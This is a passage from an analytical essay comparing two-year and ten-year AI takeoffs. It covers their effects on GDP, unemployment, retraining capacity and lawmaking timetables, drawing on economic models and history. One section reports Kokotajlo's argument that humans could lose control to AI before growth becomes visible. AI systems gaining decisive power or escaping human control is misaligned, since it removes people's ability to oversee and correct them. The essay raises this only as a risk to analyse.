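The 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the gains are in logarithms. In the "substantial" scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by 2030. GDP rises by more than this, 8 percent, because automation makes capital more profitable and the economy adds 14 percent more of it.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
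|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces workers | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
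| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, unemployment passes the peak of just under 10 percent that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so almost all of the gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would compensate cognitive workers for their losses. The split between lost wages and lost jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay falls 42 percent and their unemployment rate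 stays below 3 percent, while with very rigid wages their pay holds up and their unemployment rate reaches 24 percent.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults for their expectations and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP growing at 5.3 percent. The typical respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, but expected adoption to lag, with people using AI for only 40 percent of what it could do.

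The scenarios are less helpful for comparing takeoffs because they vary how much AI does by a fixed date. AI always does more in the faster scenarios, and the extreme scenario also assumes more replacement and fewer new tasks, so it's impossible to tell from the headline results how much of the damage comes from speed.

In the paper's starting data, AI already affects about 22 percent of cognitive work. In the substantial scenario, this share rises to 48 percent by 2030, or about 7 percentage points a year, close to the 8 points of a ten-year takeoff. In the extreme scenario, it rises about 16 points a year, the pace of a roughly five-year takeoff. None of the scenarios comes near the 40 points a year of a two-year takeoff. These comparisons are loose because "affected" tasks include many that AI only assists with.

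Even at the extreme scenario's level of AI capability, the productivity gain depends heavily on diffusion. If firms used AI for 20 percent of the instances it could handle instead of 60 percent, the formula would give a gain of about 5 percent in 2030 rather than 14 percent, a loss of about two-thirds.

Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how readily the economy adds capital. If capital responds weakly, GDP is 21 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the average wage is 9 percent lower. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, GDP is 43 percent higher and the average wage is 30 percent higher. Capital responds more fully when it has longer to adjust, so the same AI could lower wages if it arrived quickly and raise them if it arrived slowly. This is the paper's best evidence that speed itself matters, though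 it doesn't show how many years the adjustment takes.

The model leaves out recessions, financial crises and advances in robotics. It also takes AI's progress as given, so it excludes the research loop. In the model, AI does speed up the discovery of ideas in general, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. The effect is small because research still depends on physical tasks and its benefits take decades to accumulate.

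### When growth pays for more automation

GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, includes an economic loop that Korinek and colleagues leave out, in which growth funds the computing power that automates more work. According to Epoch's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth above 30 percent a year in this model requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch's researchers were surprised that such large effects appeared so far short of full automation.

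GATE gets this result even though it includes weak links. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, close to Korinek and colleagues' 0.5, and even much tighter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a large acceleration. The difference comes more from how freely money flows into AI. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes GATE's estimate that the best level of AI investment in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output. Actual investment was far lower. Epoch AI itself considers the model's default growth path far too aggressive to be plausible. GATE is more useful for showing that weak links alone don't guarantee slow growth, and that much of any slowdown would have to come from delays in investment and adoption.

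### The case for single-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue that those delays will be long. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and are sceptical only about what follows it. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

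They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In an ordinary textbook model, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears, and plausible-looking numbers produce an explosion. But Moll and Imas think such models rely on five assumptions that all have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
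- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, rather than on human services or scarce physical goods.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively.

They also recommend thinking about the level of output before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which already seems high. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

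This exercise is a good check on claims about sustained growth but is less informative about a short burst. An economy that grew by 15 percent in one year and 3 percent in each of the other fourteen would be only 74 percent larger after those fifteen years. A two-year takeoff with a short lag could produce such a burst. Not every assumption on the list seems necessary, either. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from faster general research, although it assumes rapid progress in AI and leaves out weak demand and cyberattacks.

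A long lag isn't enough to rule out double-digit growth either. With an average lag of eight years and ordinary growth of 2 percent, growth in the earlier example passes 10 percent a year if AI eventually raises output more than about 3.3-fold. Moll and Imas's conclusion therefore depends on weak links keeping the total gain fairly small, as well as on a lag spreading it out. Both are plausible, but calling double-digit growth "extremely unlikely" is a strong conclusion to draw from them.

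Moll has also bet on a weaker version of the claim. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. The bet breaks even if such growth has a 20 percent chance, so it shows only that Moll and Ho think the chance is lower. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would be just enough for MacAskill's side to win.

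### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

The main reply is that AI, unlike past technologies, can help people adopt it. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could itself rewrite a firm's software, retrain its staff and prepare its regulatory applications. It could also run a new firm that had no old habits to change. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which accompanies Korinek and colleagues' paper, attributes the extreme scenario to both self-improving AI and faster adoption.

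EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports on other work in which Imas and co-authors think the timing of AI's effects may depend on when it becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within firms. If AI could coordinate a whole firm's work, much of the need for slow human reorganisation would disappear.

If the reply is right, the length of the takeoff matters more for output than any fixed lag would suggest. Suppose each task normally takes eight years to spread, but AGI completes any remaining adoption within a year of its arrival. The whole gain then arrives by year 3 in the two-year takeoff, while the midpoint comes in year 11 in the ten-year takeoff. The gap grows from four years to eight and the ratio returns to almost 4, because AGI arrives later in the slower takeoff and so speeds up adoption later. AI short of AGI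 would probably speed up adoption too, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the broader case for explosive growth, arguing that an AI workforce can expand rapidly and that automating many tasks within a brief period would itself cause output to surge. They consider nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's. Moll and Imas also think such growth is possible in theory.

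Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries catching up with richer ones, which gives the optimists some support. An economy that had just been through a two-year takeoff would also have access to far better technology than it was using. But countries that are catching up can buy proven machines and copy firms that already know how to use them, and after a two-year takeoff there would be no such firms to copy.

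AI also can't make concrete set faster or make people prefer a robot to a human nurse. The reply is strongest for work done entirely on computers and much weaker for construction, medicine and anything that needs a permit.

### The evidence so far

Adoption is still shallow. In US Census Bureau surveys from late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. Firms that use AI do so for only some of their work, so these figures overstate its role. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and that firms used it about a tenth of the times those tasks were done. Together, these estimates imply that AI was used for about 1.4 percent of all work.

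Their formula then implies that AI had raised productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, which would be very hard to spot in national statistics. In late November, Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that the productivity boom had yet to arrive. Its absence is consistent with a later acceleration, since all three scenarios start from the same low level and diverge mostly after 2027. But it suggests that adoption has lagged behind capability so far. AI had been improving quickly for years, and firms were still doing about nine-tenths of the work it could help with in the old way.

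Other signs are ambiguous. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that businesses are spending less on AI, which could mean either weaker adoption or lower prices. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that labour's share of American income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. This measure differs from the one behind the model's 60 percent. The model predicts a falling share in every scenario, but the share was falling long before firms used AI.

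The model's assumptions give a rough estimate of the diffusion lag. If diffusion continued along the curves in the three scenarios, firms would use AI for half of the instances it can handle after about nine and a half years in the modest scenario, four in the substantial one and three in the extreme one. With these lags, the ten-year takeoff would reach the midpoint of its output gain 1.4 to 2 times as late as the two-year takeoff, which is much less than the fivefold difference in takeoff length. These are assumptions about the future, though, and the ratio would be higher if the lag shrank when AGI arrived.

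Korinek told Brown that the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising. Better data may not bring the two camps together. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how they still disagreed widely even when they had incentives to find common ground, and suggests that the disagreement comes from different beliefs about how the world changes rather than about AI.

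### Decisive events before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo objects to measuring a takeoff by GDP at all. Faster growth and a loss of human control would both be effects of more capable AI, each after its own delay, and there is no particular reason to expect growth to come first.

Accelerating the whole economy requires AI cheap enough to do millions of jobs, as well as new factories and products. Gaining decisive political or military influence might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, deployment takes so long that humans have already lost control by the time the economy responds, and world growth then jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent a year without a period of growth around 30 percent. In another, AGI is so expensive that growth rises gradually, but humans still lose control.

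Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output had barely departed from its old trend. A critic replied that Europe's own growth was already unusually fast by then. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker than it had seemed, though the argument about separate delays doesn't depend on it.

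The objection is stronger for the two-year takeoff. If lags average eight years and are spread evenly from zero to sixteen, only about 6 percent of the output gain would have arrived by the time AI could do all intellectual work, compared with about 31 percent in the ten-year takeoff. A government that waited for growth statistics to confirm the takeoff would see almost nothing before AGI arrived in the two-year case, though it would see a good deal in the ten-year case.

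## Jobs, wages and retraining

Firms that replace people with AI raise output, but the people they replace have to find other work. Their chances of finding it could depend on how many others are looking at the same time. If 500 clerks in a town lose their jobs, they will probably find new ones more easily if 50 are laid off each year for ten years than if 250 are laid off each year for two.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) varies only how quickly firms automate and keeps the eventual amount of automated work fixed, so it is unusually direct evidence on the effects of speed. Most research on automation is about how much work it will eventually take over.

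### How the queue forms

In Levy Yeyati's model, firms eventually automate 35 percent of all work, and they have already done a tenth of this when the model starts. Adoption follows an S-curve. It is slow while few firms use the technology, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when only the stragglers remain. If a is the share of eventual adoption reached so far and κ sets the speed, the share of the workforce that loses its work each year is:

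displacement = 0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

Job losses total 31.5 percent of the workforce over the whole transition, whatever its speed. With a higher κ, the same losses happen in fewer years.

People who lose their work join a queue for what the model calls adjustment, which covers everything between the old job and a new one, including courses, credentials and job search. When the queue is short, people find new work after nine and a half months on average. Levy Yeyati takes this figure from the records of displaced American workers who received federally funded training. But there are only so many instructors and training places, so the number of people who get through each year has a ceiling, Z:

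completions = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × queue / Z))

The main value of Z is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. If 1 percent of the workforce is in the queue, about 1 percent of the workforce gets through each year and the average wait is a year. If 10 percent is in the queue, only 2.6 percent of the workforce gets through each year and the average wait is nearly four years.

People in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force for good, for example through disability insurance or early retirement, and they take it if it seems better than waiting. Waiting becomes less attractive when the queue is longer, or when many retrained people enter the same occupations at once and push down pay there.

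Levy Yeyati uses survey data to estimate how readily displaced workers leave the labour force. Among displaced American workers surveyed in January 2024, about 8 percent had left, ranging from 4 percent of those under 35 to 18 percent of those aged 55 to 67. Incentives also affect whether people leave. In evidence from 2007–11, ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit lowered the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would stop looking for work from 9.3 percent to about 8.8 percent.

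### The cost of faster adoption

Levy Yeyati's main comparison is between a slower and a faster transition. In the slower one, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. In the faster one, adoption takes 4.4 years and 26 percent leave. In an economy with 100 million workers, about 2.5 million people would leave in the slower transition and 8.2 million in the faster one. Levy Yeyati tunes the slower transition to match the survey, so the 8 percent is an input and the finding is the increase of 18 percentage points.

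Retraining capacity matters about as much as speed. With half the capacity, 24 percent of displaced workers leave even in the slower transition, and 45 percent in the faster one.

Average wages would be a misleading measure of which transition went better. According to the model's wage equation, pay in the occupations that take in retrained workers falls by about 22 percent in the slower transition and 18 percent in the faster one, before counting any gains from the technology. Pay falls less in the faster transition because more displaced workers have given up on getting these jobs, which leaves fewer people competing for them.

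Faster adoption also brings forward the productivity gains from AI, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large those gains would have to be to offset the extra losses. For the faster transition to produce more market output than the slower one, AI has to raise labour productivity by 12 percent by the time adoption is complete. About two-thirds of that gain offsets careers that end early, and most of the rest offsets extra time in the queue. The threshold for welfare, which also counts the value of free time, is 7.2 percent if time outside the labour force is worth 58 percent of the earnings given up, as an experiment with job applicants suggests. Shortening the transition further, from 4.4 years to 2.2, raises the thresholds to 17.5 percent for market output and 11 percent for welfare.

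These thresholds are high compared with the three ordinary forecasts that Levy Yeyati considers, which put the gain at 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. But the thresholds are low compared with what a takeoff might bring. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32 percent by 2030, and AGI would presumably raise it more. Automating more work also raises the thresholds, though probably by less than it raises the gain. With 45 percent of work automated instead of 35 percent, the welfare threshold for the main comparison is 9.9 percent.

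By this accounting, a two-year takeoff would probably make the economy richer overall, even with a very long queue. But the accounting gives a dollar lost by a displaced worker the same weight as a dollar gained by a shareholder. So for gains as large as a takeoff might bring, the model's case for going slowly is mainly about who bears the cost.

Firms also have little reason to consider that cost. One more worker displaced at the busiest point of the slower transition causes losses worth 2.5 years of average earnings. Just under half of this comes from that worker's own transition, and the other 1.29 years fall on other people because the queue gets longer. If the worker is displaced five years later, the loss to others is only 0.46 years, partly because the model discounts later losses. A firm that doesn't bear the losses it causes others might automate during the rush even when waiting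 would be better for society.

Speeding up adoption does less additional harm when retraining capacity is very scarce than when it is moderately scarce. As capacity falls from 5.25 percent of the workforce a year to 1.3 percent, the productivity gain needed to justify faster adoption in welfare terms rises from 3.4 to 9.0 percent. At the lowest capacity considered, 0.44 percent, it falls back to 7.6 percent, because so many people already give up in the slower transition that fewer are left for the faster one to drive out.

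### Two years and ten years

Levy Yeyati doesn't discuss takeoffs, but the model's formula for peak displacement is easy to apply to them. Displacement peaks when adoption is halfway complete. If adoption takes T years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, the peak is:

peak displacement = 0.35 × ln 3 / T

This gives 3.8 percent of the workforce a year in a ten-year takeoff and 19 percent a year in a two-year takeoff. These figures are extrapolated, and the two-year case is slightly faster than anything in the paper.

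Nobody has measured the American labour market's capacity to absorb displaced workers. Levy Yeyati sets it at 2.6 percent, the peak of the 14.6-year transition, so any faster transition exceeds it by construction. The size of the excess is more informative. The ten-year peak is about 1.5 times capacity, and the two-year peak is more than 7 times capacity.

A government could plausibly close the smaller gap. Capacity would have to grow by about 8 percent a year to match the ten-year peak in year five, but sevenfold in the first year to match the two-year peak. AI tutors might supply much of the teaching, but people would still need credentials and an employer willing to hire them. The main US federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. By comparison, 2.6 percent of the American workforce is more than four million people, although the model's capacity also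 includes everyone who finds new work without formal training.

If nobody gave up, the queue would peak at about 8 percent of the workforce in the ten-year case, when the average wait would be around three years. In the two-year case it would peak at about 24 percent, with a wait of around nine years. In practice many people would leave rather than wait. If adoption took only two years, the share leaving would probably be higher than the 26 percent in Levy Yeyati's 4.4-year transition.

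At this capacity, finding new work for everyone would take at least twelve years, however fast the takeoff. A slower takeoff wouldn't shorten that time, but it would let more people keep their old jobs while they wait.

The result also depends on the share of work that firms eventually automate. The ten-year peak stays within capacity if that share is below about 24 percent, but the two-year peak does so only below about 5 percent. With AGI, the final share might well be higher than Levy Yeyati's 35 percent, and then even the ten-year peak would exceed capacity.

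The weakest step in the extrapolation is assuming that adoption takes as long as the takeoff, because the diffusion lag spreads out the job losses. The next table applies the simple lag model from the discussion of output, assuming that firms eventually automate 35 percent of work.

| Average diffusion lag | Workforce displaced in the worst year, two-year takeoff | Workforce displaced in the worst year, ten-year takeoff |
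|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 year | 15% | 3.5% |
| 3 years | 6% | 3.5% |
| 8 years | 2.2% | 2.2% |

With an average lag of eight years, both takeoffs stay within the assumed capacity. With a lag of one year, the two-year takeoff displaces more than four times as many people in its worst year as the ten-year takeoff does in its worst year. The case for worrying about a two-year takeoff therefore depends on firms adopting AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

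AI had displaced few people by early 2026, at least in Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys about chatbots to Danish employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and workers reported benefits, but there was no measurable effect on earnings or hours. These results would be consistent with either the early part of an S-curve or a technology that mostly helps people do their existing jobs.

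### Jobs within reach

A single queue leaves out which jobs people can move to. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) finds that AI, like earlier automation, affects clusters of occupations that need similar skills. A data analyst could retrain fairly easily as a market researcher, but AI threatens market research too.

To measure how much this matters, Fan scored 306 occupations on the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they require, then used ChatGPT to rate how easily technology could take over each of about 19,000 tasks. Changes in American employment and wages between 1980 and 2010 show how readily workers moved.

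If moving between any two occupations is equally easy, as in standard models, a 1 percent rise in an occupation's relative pay increases its relative employment by about 3.1 percent. Allowing for skills, the response is 4.8 percent among cognitive occupations but only 1.1 percent between occupations that need different kinds of skill. Workers therefore move most easily into jobs that need similar skills, which offer the least protection from automation. By changing occupation, workers affected by automation recovered only about 20 percent of their lost wages, compared with the 30 percent that a standard model predicts.

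Fan then compares the gradual spread of automation since 1985 with a case in which AI reaches the same scale by 2030. In the gradual case, workers changing occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the change in demand for workers, but wage gaps of up to 50 percent still opened between the most and least exposed occupations. In the faster case, these moves would at first absorb less than a third of the change, and wages would fall sharply. Changing occupation would recover only about a third of the losses during the transition.

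This supports Levy Yeyati's conclusion that speed matters, through a mechanism that doesn't depend on a shortage of training places. But Fan's slow case lasts about four decades and the fast one about five years. A ten-year takeoff is much closer to the fast case, so the results suggest it would also leave many people without time to move.

### The case for gradual adoption

If rapid change hurts people who can't move quickly, governments might be wise to slow it down. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) study this with a model in which workers start on separate "islands", each representing an occupation or part of an industry. A new technology or cheaper imports reduce wages on some islands, and workers leave those islands at a constant rate.

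The rate that matches the wage losses of Americans in routine jobs is very low, with only 2.7 percent of the affected workers able to move each year. At that rate, 5 percent have moved after two years and 24 percent after ten, so the extra eight years would help about a fifth of the affected workers.

This is hard to reconcile with Levy Yeyati's nine and a half months, though the two figures measure different things. The training records follow people who lost a job and enrolled on a course, whereas Lehr and Restrepo infer their rate from how long wages stayed low, including the wages of people who never left their occupation. Which figure is used greatly affects how the two takeoffs compare. If most people can move within a year given enough training places, a ten-year takeoff could go fairly well and a two-year one very badly. If the average move takes 37 years, as a rate of 2.7 percent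 implies, most affected workers lose out in both.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the best response to the automation of routine jobs would have been a temporary tax of 7.5 to 10 percent on the technology from 1985 to 1995, phased out over the following decades. The automation left the affected workers 1 to 3 percent worse off over their lifetimes. The tax would have removed that loss and made them up to 1 percent better off.

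However, they find no overall benefit from slower technological progress, even without such a tax. A small tax reduces output only slightly, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower progress means going without the extra output and raises no revenue. By this reasoning, a two-year takeoff in AI's capabilities with a temporary tax on its use could be better for workers and everyone else than a ten-year takeoff without one, if the government could introduce the tax in time.

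Lehr and Restrepo also study a reform on almost the same timescales as the two takeoffs. Colombia began cutting its tariffs in 1990 and had lowered them by 37.5 percent within two years. They calculate that the best policy would have kept a quarter of the original tariffs in place ten years after the reform began. The rapid cut would have made sense only if 20 percent of the affected workers could move each year, but the evidence pointed to about 3 percent.

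Workers' limited access to credit is another reason to automate slowly. In *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), displaced workers expect their incomes to recover eventually but can't borrow enough to live on until then. Firms don't take this into account, so they automate too soon. Slowing them down improves efficiency even if the government isn't trying to reduce inequality.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the American economy, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level if the government does nothing, and 22 years under the best policy. That policy is a tax that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and disappears by year 25. Workers in automated jobs gain 0.80 percent, measured in lifetime consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and future generations lose 0.08 percent. Giving the affected workers the same benefit through wage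 supplements would cost about $20,000 each, and far more in total than the US budgets for workers displaced by trade.

The overall gain in welfare is only 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 percent in a 2022 draft, so the argument for slowing down is more secure than any estimate of how much it would help. Both tax studies concern changes that take decades. A takeoff would cut incomes much faster, which should make borrowing constraints worse, but neither model was built for changes that fast.

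### Waiting for the next generation

Economies also adjust when older workers retire and younger ones choose different careers. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) shows that this matters more for some technologies than for others.

After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for manufacturing workers, and employment in the most affected occupations grew quickly. Older and younger workers moved into these jobs at similar rates. After 1980, computers raised wages in occupations that used them heavily, but relative employment there didn't start growing until after 2000, and all of that growth came from younger workers. Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the new jobs were from people's existing skills. A farm worker in 1900 had less to learn before working in a factory than a typical worker in 1980 had before working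 as a scientist or manager.

If careers last about 40 years and workers are spread evenly across ages, a quarter of the workforce retires during a ten-year takeoff and 5 percent during a two-year one. A 16-year-old at the start of the ten-year takeoff could see which occupations were shrinking before choosing what to study. Someone who began a three-year degree at the start of the two-year takeoff would graduate after AI had become able to do all intellectual work.

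Ten years would therefore allow much more adjustment between generations than two, though still far less than a full generational turnover. In a 2025 column, Adão and colleagues apply their findings to AI and argue that the main challenge is still to equip workers with relevant skills. This only works if young people can tell which skills will stay relevant, and during a ten-year takeoff those skills might change while they were still studying.

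### The China shock and the telephone operators

The China shock, the growth of Chinese imports after 1990, is a useful check on these models because economists have followed the affected workers for many years. Autor and colleagues, whose 2014 results Lehr and Restrepo use, found that between 1992 and 2007 the average American worker in an exposed industry earned half a year's pay less in total than similar workers elsewhere. Levy Yeyati, in the February 2026 version of *Too Fast to Adjust*, cites evidence that wages and employment in the affected areas stayed low for over a decade and that many people left the labour force permanently.

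These losses are surprisingly persistent for such a small shock. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that it directly affected only 1.6 percent of the American workforce. At their peaks, the ten-year takeoff in the extrapolation would displace that many people in about five months, and the two-year takeoff in about one month.

A national retraining system with room for 2.6 percent of the workforce every year should have absorbed the China shock easily. The shock still caused lasting damage, which suggests that training places weren't the main constraint. Displaced workers had skills that few other employers wanted, and many lived in places where those employers were struggling too. Levy Yeyati's model includes neither problem, so it probably understates the harm from a ten-year takeoff. It may also overstate how much of that harm more retraining places could prevent.

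The automation of telephone exchanges had a better outcome, at least for some people. In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. By 1940, AT&T had installed mechanical switches for over half of the US telephone network. The change was gradual nationally but abrupt locally, because a smaller city usually switched all its subscribers at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a city switched.

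The next generation of young women was just as likely to have a job. Many became secretaries or typists, often in industries that hadn't employed such workers before, and others found lower-paid work in restaurants. Their wages don't appear to have fallen much overall. The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working than similar women in cities that still had manual exchanges, and those who did work tended to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have stopped working.

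These results fit Adão and colleagues' account, in which the economy adjusts through younger workers. They also show that an economy can absorb very sudden job losses if they affect a small enough part of it. About 2 percent of young women with jobs in the affected cities were operators, and demand for office workers was growing elsewhere. Where demand was weak, as in the Great Depression, the job losses tended to outweigh the new opportunities. A two-year takeoff would affect every city in the same few years, so fewer places would have spare demand for workers.

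AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to how closely operators' work was tied to almost everything else in the business. The company had to redesign its operations around the machines before it could replace people, and even then automation was profitable only in larger markets. If AI faces similar obstacles, jobs will disappear much more slowly than AI advances in either takeoff. If AI can do the redesigning itself, AT&T's experience is weaker evidence that job losses will be slow.

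### When AI takes the next job too

All of these models and examples assume that displaced workers can move into other kinds of work. In Levy Yeyati's model, the occupations they move into use a separate technology that AI doesn't affect. The telephone operators' daughters could become typists because automatic switchboards didn't replace typists. During a takeoff, AI gradually becomes able to do the other intellectual jobs as well.

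Suppose someone loses an intellectual job on the first day of a takeoff and takes a nine-and-a-half-month course to retrain for another. If AI learns the remaining tasks at a steady rate and nobody can predict the order, it will take over the new job's tasks an average of 4.6 years after the course in the ten-year takeoff and seven months after it in the two-year one. Both periods would be longer if firms were slow to adopt AI. The course could pay for itself in the ten-year takeoff but probably not in the two-year one.

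The slower takeoff also has a drawback, because the same person might have to retrain two or three times, each time taking a training place that someone else needs. In the two-year case, people would at least find out quickly which jobs were left, and fewer would spend years preparing for careers that were about to disappear.

New kinds of work might appear in the meantime, as they did for young women in the 1920s and 1930s. In an extension of the February version, Levy Yeyati treats the creation of new tasks as a process with its own speed. If that speed doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, more new jobs would appear before the old ones are gone in a ten-year takeoff than in a two-year one. But this helps only if people do the new work, and AI could take over the intellectual part of it too.

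Fan's results suggest that the safest occupations for displaced office workers would also be the hardest for them to enter. An analyst who moves into management is currently better protected than one who moves into market research, but by the end of a takeoff AI would be able to do most of a manager's work. That would leave mainly physical or interpersonal work, such as plumbing or nursing, where office experience helps least. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of American workers, so if most of those workers had to leave, the other occupations would have to take in more people than they employ now.

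## Laws, elections and public institutions

Training places, wage supplements and temporary taxes on automation need a legislature to approve them and officials to run them. Legislatures and government offices follow timetables that have little to do with how fast AI improves, and many of those timetables are longer than a two-year takeoff would be.

Part of the delay comes from ordinary work, such as gathering evidence, drafting a text and negotiating over it. Officials also need time to learn. A government that wants to test AI models has to create the posts, fill them and wait for the new staff to become good at the job, by which time the models may have changed.

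Other delays are deliberate. Notice periods let people object to a rule before it binds them, courts have to hear both sides, and fixed terms of office stop a government from postponing an election it expects to lose. Making the work easier doesn't shorten these delays. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought give an example from 2020, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

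### Two calendars

| Process | Usual length | In a two-year takeoff | In a ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 1 year | 2 | 10 |
| US congressional election | Every 2 years | 1 | 5 |
| US presidential election | Every 4 years | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |
| European Parliament election | Every 5 years | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| US federal lawsuit that goes to trial | About 3 years | 0 | 3 in a row |
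| Law like the EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 0 | 3 in a row |
| The same law, from proposal to its main duties | 6.6 years | 0 | 1 |

These counts make the two-year case look better than it is, because institutions take time to react. American federal agencies start planning a budget about 18 months before the money becomes available. This example assumes that an agency starts planning on the first day of a takeoff, and that the share of intellectual tasks AI can do rises in a straight line from 20 to 100 percent over the takeoff. By the time the agency can spend the money, AI can do 80 percent of the tasks in the two-year case and 32 percent in the ten-year case.

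Elections could also come too late to shape a two-year takeoff. If the takeoff began in the January after a congressional election, the next election would be 22 months later, and the winners would take office just as AI became able to do all intellectual work. In a ten-year takeoff, voters could elect a government for its AI policy and replace it if the policy failed, and the next government would still have time to try something else.

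Workers and firms can adjust gradually, but an unfinished law usually has no legal force. An extra year therefore helps a great deal if it gives a legislature enough time to finish a law, and may help very little otherwise.

### A century in ten years, or in two

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would have happened if all the scientific, technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had taken place in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

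A tenfold speedup in technology could change the course of history, not just shorten it, because people wouldn't think, learn or negotiate ten times faster too. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

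Compressing the century into two years instead of ten makes everything another five times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts about six hours, and Kennedy has four minutes. A bomb test comes 40 days after the discovery of fission. In the second version, people are awake for 20 minutes a day.

The effect on fixed schedules is easier to see in ordinary government. If the century from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into ten years, the FDA's 15-day notice period would span five months of change. If it were compressed into two years, the same period would span two years of change. Calvin Coolidge, whose presidential term began in March 1925, would still have been in office for the Cuban missile crisis in the ten-year version. In the two-year version, the whole century would have fitted into the first half of his term, and voters would have had only one congressional election, in November 1926,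 when history had already reached about 2017.

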